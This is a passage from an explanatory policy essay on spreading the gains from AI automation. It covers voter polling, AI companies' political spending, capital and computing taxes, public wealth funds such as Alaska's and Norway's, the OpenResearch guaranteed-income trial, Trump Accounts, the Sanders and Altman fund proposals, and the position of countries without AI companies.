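If Borretti is right, someone who buys shares to escape the underclass gains a few comfortable years at most. The essay also implies that rich and poor share an interest in keeping governments under human and democratic control. Some AI executives might find that a better reason than fairness to support checks on power.

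### Are voters using their leverage?

Sun describes an event in San Francisco in February 2026 at which the Democratic pollster David Shor presented surveys to AI employees and campaigners. In one survey, 79 percent of American voters were worried that the government had no plan to protect workers, and 72 percent were worried that AI would drive down wages for people like them.

These numbers probably overstate how much the issue matters at elections. People readily say they are worried when a pollster names a danger, and the polls don't show how many would change their vote over AI. Shor was also speaking at a fundraiser for a campaign to get Democratic politicians to take up job losses from AI.

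He found that a universal basic income was unpopular with voters, while a federal job guarantee had real support. One of the most effective advertisements his firm tested promised to make the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI pay their fair share. Voters seem to want work as well as money, perhaps because they sense that a job gives them some independence. But a guaranteed job would restore their bargaining power only if someone needed the work, because a government that invented tasks to keep people busy would lose nothing if they went on strike.

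AI companies and executives are already funding opposing sides in elections. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, had introduced safety rules for large AI developers and proposed taxing AI to fund direct payments to Americans. By April 2026, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent more than $2 million on advertisements against him, while Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supported him. Spending on this scale suggests that the donors think politicians still have power. But it also fits Kulveit and colleagues' warning that economic power turns into political power, even though some of the money helped a candidate who wants to tax the industry.

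The companies have proposed some of the concessions that Leicht expects. In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals for higher taxes on capital and a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. When Sun asked which bills OpenAI supported, a spokesperson declined to name any. A year earlier, the company had removed a cap on how much its investors could earn.

*Position* argues that governments should pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to help citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that passing a law early may not be enough, because a later government can repeal it if nobody can stop it. Acting early still helps, because people defend benefits they already receive more fiercely than proposed ones. Congress created Social Security in 1935, and it has survived partly because every generation of recipients has voted to keep it.

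## Which policies could spread the gains, and which countries could use them?

A government could spread the gains from automation by taxing the owners of capital or by owning some of the capital itself, and either method can raise the same amount of money. American politicians and AI companies proposed both in 2026, but the only nationwide scheme Congress has enacted is a small program of investment accounts for children. Most countries have no large AI company to tax, but the richer ones can buy shares in foreign companies. Poor countries can't afford enough shares to make much difference, so they would depend on cheap AI services and help from abroad.

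| Policy | What the government taxes or owns | Who gets the money | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Whatever tax pays for it | Everyone, or people below an income limit | It costs a lot, and a later government can cut it |
| Tax on income from capital | Profits, dividends and gains on sold shares | Whoever the budget favours | Owners put off selling or move profits abroad |
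| Wealth or inheritance tax | Everything a person owns, each year or at death | Whoever the budget favours | Nobody knows what a private company is worth |
| Tax on computing | Chips, electricity or AI services | Whoever the budget favours | Useful AI costs more, and data centres go elsewhere |
| Public wealth fund | Shares and other assets | All citizens, in cash or public services | It shrinks relative to private wealth if it pays out too much |
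| Accounts for children | Nothing, since the children own the shares | Each child on reaching 18 | Richer parents add more |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Shares in a few companies | The government or all citizens | The government gains from protecting those companies |

### What a fifth of the capital would pay

Suppose capital earns 80 percent of national income, as it might in a heavily automated economy, and a public fund owns a fifth of all capital. The fund receives a fifth of that 80 percent, so it can pay out 16 percent of national income in equal shares. If national income is $80,000 per person, each person gets $12,800 a year, and a family of four with no jobs and no capital receives $51,200 a year.

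A 20 percent tax on all income from capital would raise the same amount in the first year but more in later years. A fund that pays out everything it earns doesn't grow. If private owners earn 10 percent and reinvest half of it, their capital grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years. By then the fund owns 11 percent of all capital and can pay out only 9 percent of national income. To keep its 20 percent share of all capital, the fund would have to reinvest half of its earnings too, which would leave 8 percent of national income for payments, while the tax would still raise 16 percent.

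The fund's advantage is that it can own things the government can't tax, such as shares in foreign companies.

### A thousand dollars a month

However a government raises the money, it could pay it out in cash. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of such payments in Texas and Illinois, which the non-profit OpenResearch helped to run. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The groups were chosen at random, so later differences between them were probably due to the extra money.

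The participants were aged 21 to 40. Their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent. Pathways to Work, a federal guide to research on employment programmes, reports that the trial left out households in subsidised housing and those in which someone received disability benefits. New laws protected the participants from losing benefits that depend on income.

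People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. The recipients' labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower, and they earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. For each dollar a household received, its other income was 29 cents lower. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so a typical household lost about $3,300 of other income and was still about $8,100 better off.

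The money helped people's careers less than many supporters had hoped. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They took slightly longer to find work, but the jobs they found were no better. They were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one. Younger participants may have studied a little more. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

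Participants also seem to have saved very little of the $1,000 a month, which is understandable for people with low incomes. Nearly all of it went on extra spending or working less, so it made them more comfortable without giving them much capital.

Smaller payments have had less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite a programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months, and one that gave $333 a month to new mothers in four cities. Neither had a detectable effect on employment.

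OpenResearch cautions that cash can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. The trial also can't show what a national programme would do. A thousand recipients are too few to push up rents, and they knew the money would stop after three years, so most had good reason to keep a job. Nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments, whereas giving $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP.

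In a fully automated economy, the lost hours would hardly matter, but the payment would have to replace a wage, and $12,000 a year is far too little.

### Taxing owners

Income taxes miss much of what rich people gain. A founder whose shares rise by $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain until she sells them. She can live on loans secured by the shares, and under American law her heirs can sell them after her death without paying income tax on that gain.

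An annual wealth tax would apply to her, but officials would need to know what her shares were worth. The valuation OpenAI sought from investors fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion within two months, so a 2 percent tax on its owners would have raised $28 billion at the first valuation and $25 billion at the second. Owners without enough cash to pay the tax would have had to sell shares that don't trade on a public market.

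An inheritance tax needs a valuation only once in a generation, but it gives families decades to move money into trusts. The American estate tax exempts the first $15 million each person leaves. If people lived much longer, the tax would collect very little.

Taking payment in shares avoids most of the valuation problem, because a tenth of someone's shares is the same number of shares at any price, but it doesn't stop owners from moving their wealth. A company can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary for the right to use it, so the profit is recorded there. Trammell and Patel therefore think taxes on capital would have to be global. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large companies, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts.

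A tax on computing is easier to measure, since chips and electricity are hard to hide. It could also support wages by raising the ceiling on pay in Restrepo's model. If replacing a bookkeeper costs $25 an hour in computing power, a 20 percent tax would let her earn up to $30. But it would also make it more expensive for a hospital to read scans with AI, and companies could build their next data centres in another country. A tax on AI services sold to local customers would be harder to avoid by moving data centres, and a country without any AI companies could collect it too.

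### Alaska, Norway and the size of a fund

Alaska and Norway have both built public funds from oil money, but they use them differently. Alaska's fund is worth more than $80 billion and pays a yearly dividend to every eligible resident, which was $1,606 in 2019 and $1,000 in 2025. The state takes about 5 percent of the fund a year, or more than $5,000 per resident, and spends most of it on public services. Norway pays no dividend, and its government aims to spend about 3 percent of its fund a year, roughly $9,000 per Norwegian, through the ordinary budget.

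The table compares them with American proposals and with the accounts Congress has created. The third row is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, and the fourth is an idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The figures for Altman's idea assume it would cover the same companies as the bill and pay out 5 percent a year.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
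| Norway | more than $1.7 trillion | over $300,000 | none in cash |
| Alaska | more than $80 billion | about $110,000 | $1,000 (2025) |
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | about $20,000 | about $1,000 |
| 5 percent of the same companies | $700 billion | about $2,000 | about $100 |
| Trump Accounts | $9 billion | about $150 per child | none before age 18 |

A US fund would need more than $100 trillion to hold as much per person as Norway's. American households own shares worth $74 trillion in total. Norway could build its fund because it has fewer than 6 million people and found an enormous amount of oil.

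### Why buying early costs less

A government that has no oil revenue and wants a fund must buy the assets or take them from somebody. If it buys, it pays less before prices rise. Suppose a country's capital is worth $100 trillion today and automation raises that to $300 trillion. A fifth of it would cost $20 trillion now and $60 trillion later. A single company's price can rise even faster. Five percent of Anthropic cost about $3 billion in March 2025 and $75 billion when the company went public, ignoring the new shares issued in between.

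Governments can't count on gains like that, because today's prices already include investors' hopes for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out that investors put too much money into canals, railways and internet companies before prices crashed. A government that borrowed to buy stakes at the peak would still owe the money after they lost value.

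The bet could still be worth making, because a fund of shares insures a country against automation much as it insures a single worker. If AI disappoints, the fund loses money, but people keep their jobs and can pay taxes to cover the loss. Buying some shares each year would also make the government less likely to buy them all at peak prices.

A government that collects a tax in shares spends no cash to acquire them, however high their price. But after prices rise, the owners have more to lose from the tax and more money to spend lobbying against it.

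### Accounts for children

A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts that hold American shares in a child's name. The government pays in $1,000 for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, according to the programme's website, *The American Dream Starts Now*, and up to $5,000 a year can be added. In October 2026, the Treasury began opening accounts automatically for up to 60 million children, according to CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids*. But parents must still claim the $1,000 separately, according to Stoddard's *How to claim your child's Trump Account* (2026).

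Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.01 percent of the value of the shares American households own.

The accounts give capital to children whose parents have none, but they could also widen the wealth gap between children. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. If the parents also add $5,000 every year, the child has about $143,000, or sixty times as much. To narrow the gap, a government could pay more into the accounts of children whose parents can't add anything.

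### Half of OpenAI, or a twentieth?

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that ownership has to spread because wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a national wealth fund for this purpose, partly paid for by AI companies. According to The Next Web (2026), the paper also suggested taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour working week. The Decoder reports that it suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners as well. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the public 5 percent of its shares, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

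Sanders wants ten times as much. The bill he introduced in June, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would work like this:

1. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax of 50 percent, in shares instead of cash. Large companies with other businesses have to separate their AI business first.
2. The shares go into a public fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.
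3. The commissioners use the fund's votes and board seats to block decisions that they think would harm the public.
4. The fund pays a dividend to everyone in the country. Later it could also help pay for health care, education and housing.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would come to more than $1,000 per person. That is about one month's payment in the OpenResearch trial. It isn't clear where the cash would come from, because several of these companies lose money. OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The fund could sell 5 percent of its shares every year, but after 14 years it would have only about half left.

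The press release also promises that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if their value falls. The government would lose no money of its own, but the fund would be worth less and people's dividends would shrink.

*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under Republicans, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. He signed an order in February 2025 calling for an American sovereign wealth fund, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, and in 2026 he discussed government stakes with AI companies. As of July, the White House had published no details.

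The government has already announced about 30 deals for stakes in companies in other industries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, and owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which it paid for with leftover grant money. These deals are a poor model for a public fund because citizens would struggle to find out what they owned or what it earned. The government's stakes appear in no public securities filings, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Federal budget rules also count share purchases as spending and barely record the returns.

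Public stakes also give the government a reason to protect the companies it should be regulating. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government would profit from helping them grow. If a new safety rule cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a government with 5 percent would lose $5 billion, and one with half would lose $50 billion. Sanders's commissioners could vote for safer decisions, but doing so might shrink the dividend. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The June *Fortune* article calls a stake in companies that lose so much money a bailout. That description would fit if the government bought its shares, but not if the companies gave them away, because they would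 receive no cash.

A fund that bought shares across the whole stock market would have less of this problem, because it would also own AI companies' customers and rivals. It would also be more likely to share in the gains, because if competition forces AI companies to sell their services cheaply, much of the profit from AI will go to the banks, drug makers and retailers that use it.

### Would redistribution do more harm than good?

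Some critics say that redistribution discourages work. The OpenResearch trial partly supports this claim, since households' other income fell by 29 cents for each dollar they received. That drop matters while the economy needs workers, but it is moderate.

The tax's effect on investment could matter more in an automated economy. Someone who wants to keep 5 percent a year has to earn 6.25 percent before a 20 percent tax, so projects that would earn 5.5 or 6 percent don't go ahead. Slower growth would eventually mean smaller payments for everyone. A one-time tax on existing shares avoids this only if investors believe the government won't repeat it.

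Another objection is that people who live on public payments depend on whoever controls the payments. Alaska's dividend has gone up and down with the state's budget as well as with its fund. Shares in a person's own name are harder for a government to take back, but someone with $20,000 of shares and no wage would probably sell them within months. A government could prevent that by giving each citizen shares that pay dividends but can't be sold, although a later government could still change the rules. Under any of these policies, it is unclear whether governments would still have reason to look after people whose work they didn't need.

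It may also be too early to act. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread AI disruption in the job market as of July 2026. Tawil recommends measures that would be useful whether AI replaces workers quickly or slowly, such as better data, training linked to real jobs and trials of wage insurance. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, so it doesn't help people who can't find another job. If an accountant's salary falls from $80,000 to $50,000 and the insurance covers half of the loss, she gets $15,000 a year for a limited time.

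The argument for waiting is much stronger for a guaranteed income than for a public fund or children's accounts. Congress could start a guaranteed income within a year or two of a collapse in wages, as long as it could tax the owners of capital, but a public fund and children's accounts need decades to grow. Congress could also pass a tax now that takes effect only if the labour share falls below a chosen level. This tax would cost nothing if the forecasts of mass automation turned out to be wrong.

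### Countries with no AI company to tax

All these American proposals would pay Americans, although the companies earn money worldwide. If Sanders's fund shared its dividend among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43 a year.

Other countries could lose jobs to American AI without gaining anything they can tax. Suppose an American airline pays $8 million a year for a call centre in Manila and replaces it with an American AI service that costs $3 million. The Philippines loses the $8 million and the taxes on it. The United States can tax the airline's extra profit and most of the AI company's profit, but the Philippines has nothing to tax because the new contract is between two American companies. If a bank in Manila replaced its own staff with AI, the government could tax the bank's higher profit and charge sales tax on the AI service, but it still couldn't tax most of the AI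 company's profit.

Countries that try to tax foreign technology companies on their local sales also risk a trade dispute. Canada dropped such a tax in 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could reverse developing countries' gains from trade over the past half-century. AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many of these countries sell, while a few companies in rich countries take most of the profit. The economists therefore want international rules that share the gains, as well as better policies within each country.

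Research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggests that poor countries are less exposed to AI but also less able to benefit from it. A 2024 IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. A 2025 IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In its model, better preparation and easier access to the technology narrowed the gap but were unlikely to close it.

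Access to leading AI models could get harder for countries outside the United States. Leicht notes that Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026 to a limited list of users, which included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, a few American firms had a head start of about two months. The American government later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, and this in effect cut foreign users off from another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

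### What they could do instead

Leicht is most worried about "middle powers", rich countries such as Germany and Japan that have no leading AI company. They may be tempted to rely on their own AI. A government might start by requiring its ministries to buy domestic systems, and then push private companies to do the same. If the domestic systems were worse, those companies would fall behind foreign competitors and need protection too. South Korea and Taiwan once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world and could catch up. Leicht doubts that ageing countries could catch up while AI speeds up growth elsewhere.

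He recommends that they bargain for access to American AI. A country could offer sites, electricity or money for data centres in return for guaranteed use of the models run there. It could also strengthen industries that AI companies can't do without, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment or South Korean memory chips, and those that make physical things AI has designed. For workers, he suggests the Danish approach, in which employers can dismiss people easily but the state pays them generous temporary benefits and retrains them.

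A strong position in the supply chain also solves part of the tax problem. The Netherlands has no leading AI company, but it can tax the profits of ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips. Data centres employ few people, but a country that hosts them can charge for land and power. Leicht admits that none of these positions is permanent and that his plan would leave countries relying heavily on American technology. His case also depends on the best models staying well ahead of the rest.

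Countries can also buy shares. Norway's fund and Singapore's GIC own parts of American technology companies, so Norwegians and Singaporeans gain when those companies do. Britain's new AI fund, which invests in domestic start-ups, has £500 million, or about £7 per resident, and would have to be far larger to replace people's wages.

Poor countries can't save enough to follow Norway. Suppose a country with an income of $2,000 per person puts 1 percent of it, or $20 per person, into a fund of foreign shares every year and earns 10 percent a year. After 20 years the fund has about $1,150 per person and can pay each person $57 a year.

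### Cheap AI where experts are scarce

A more hopeful argument is that poor countries have the most to gain from cheap expertise. An AI system that reads X-rays saves a radiologist in Boston some time, but in a district with one doctor for 20,000 people, it may give patients the only reading they will ever get. The same goes for tutoring, legal advice and help with crops. People in poor countries benefited greatly from mobile phones without owning the companies that made them.

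Some evidence from rich countries supports this. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI helped new and less skilled customer support agents most, so countries with few experienced professionals might gain more than others. Such uses probably don't need the newest model. Leicht's concern about delays applies mainly to areas like cyberdefence and financial trading, where an AI system has to beat a rival's. But he also worries that Chinese companies may stop releasing models that anyone can run.

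Cheap AI still needs electricity, internet connections and clinics with medicine in stock, which helps explain why the IMF economists expect AI to raise growth more in rich countries. But growth is an incomplete measure of the benefits, because GDP may hardly change when a free chatbot correctly tells a mother that her child needs to go to the hospital.

The poorest countries might gain more than they lose, since they have few office jobs to lose and a severe shortage of experts. Countries such as India and the Philippines, which have grown richer partly by doing office work for foreign companies, are in more danger. A former call centre worker in Manila could get excellent medical advice from AI for free and still be unable to pay her rent, and her government would have less tax revenue to help her.
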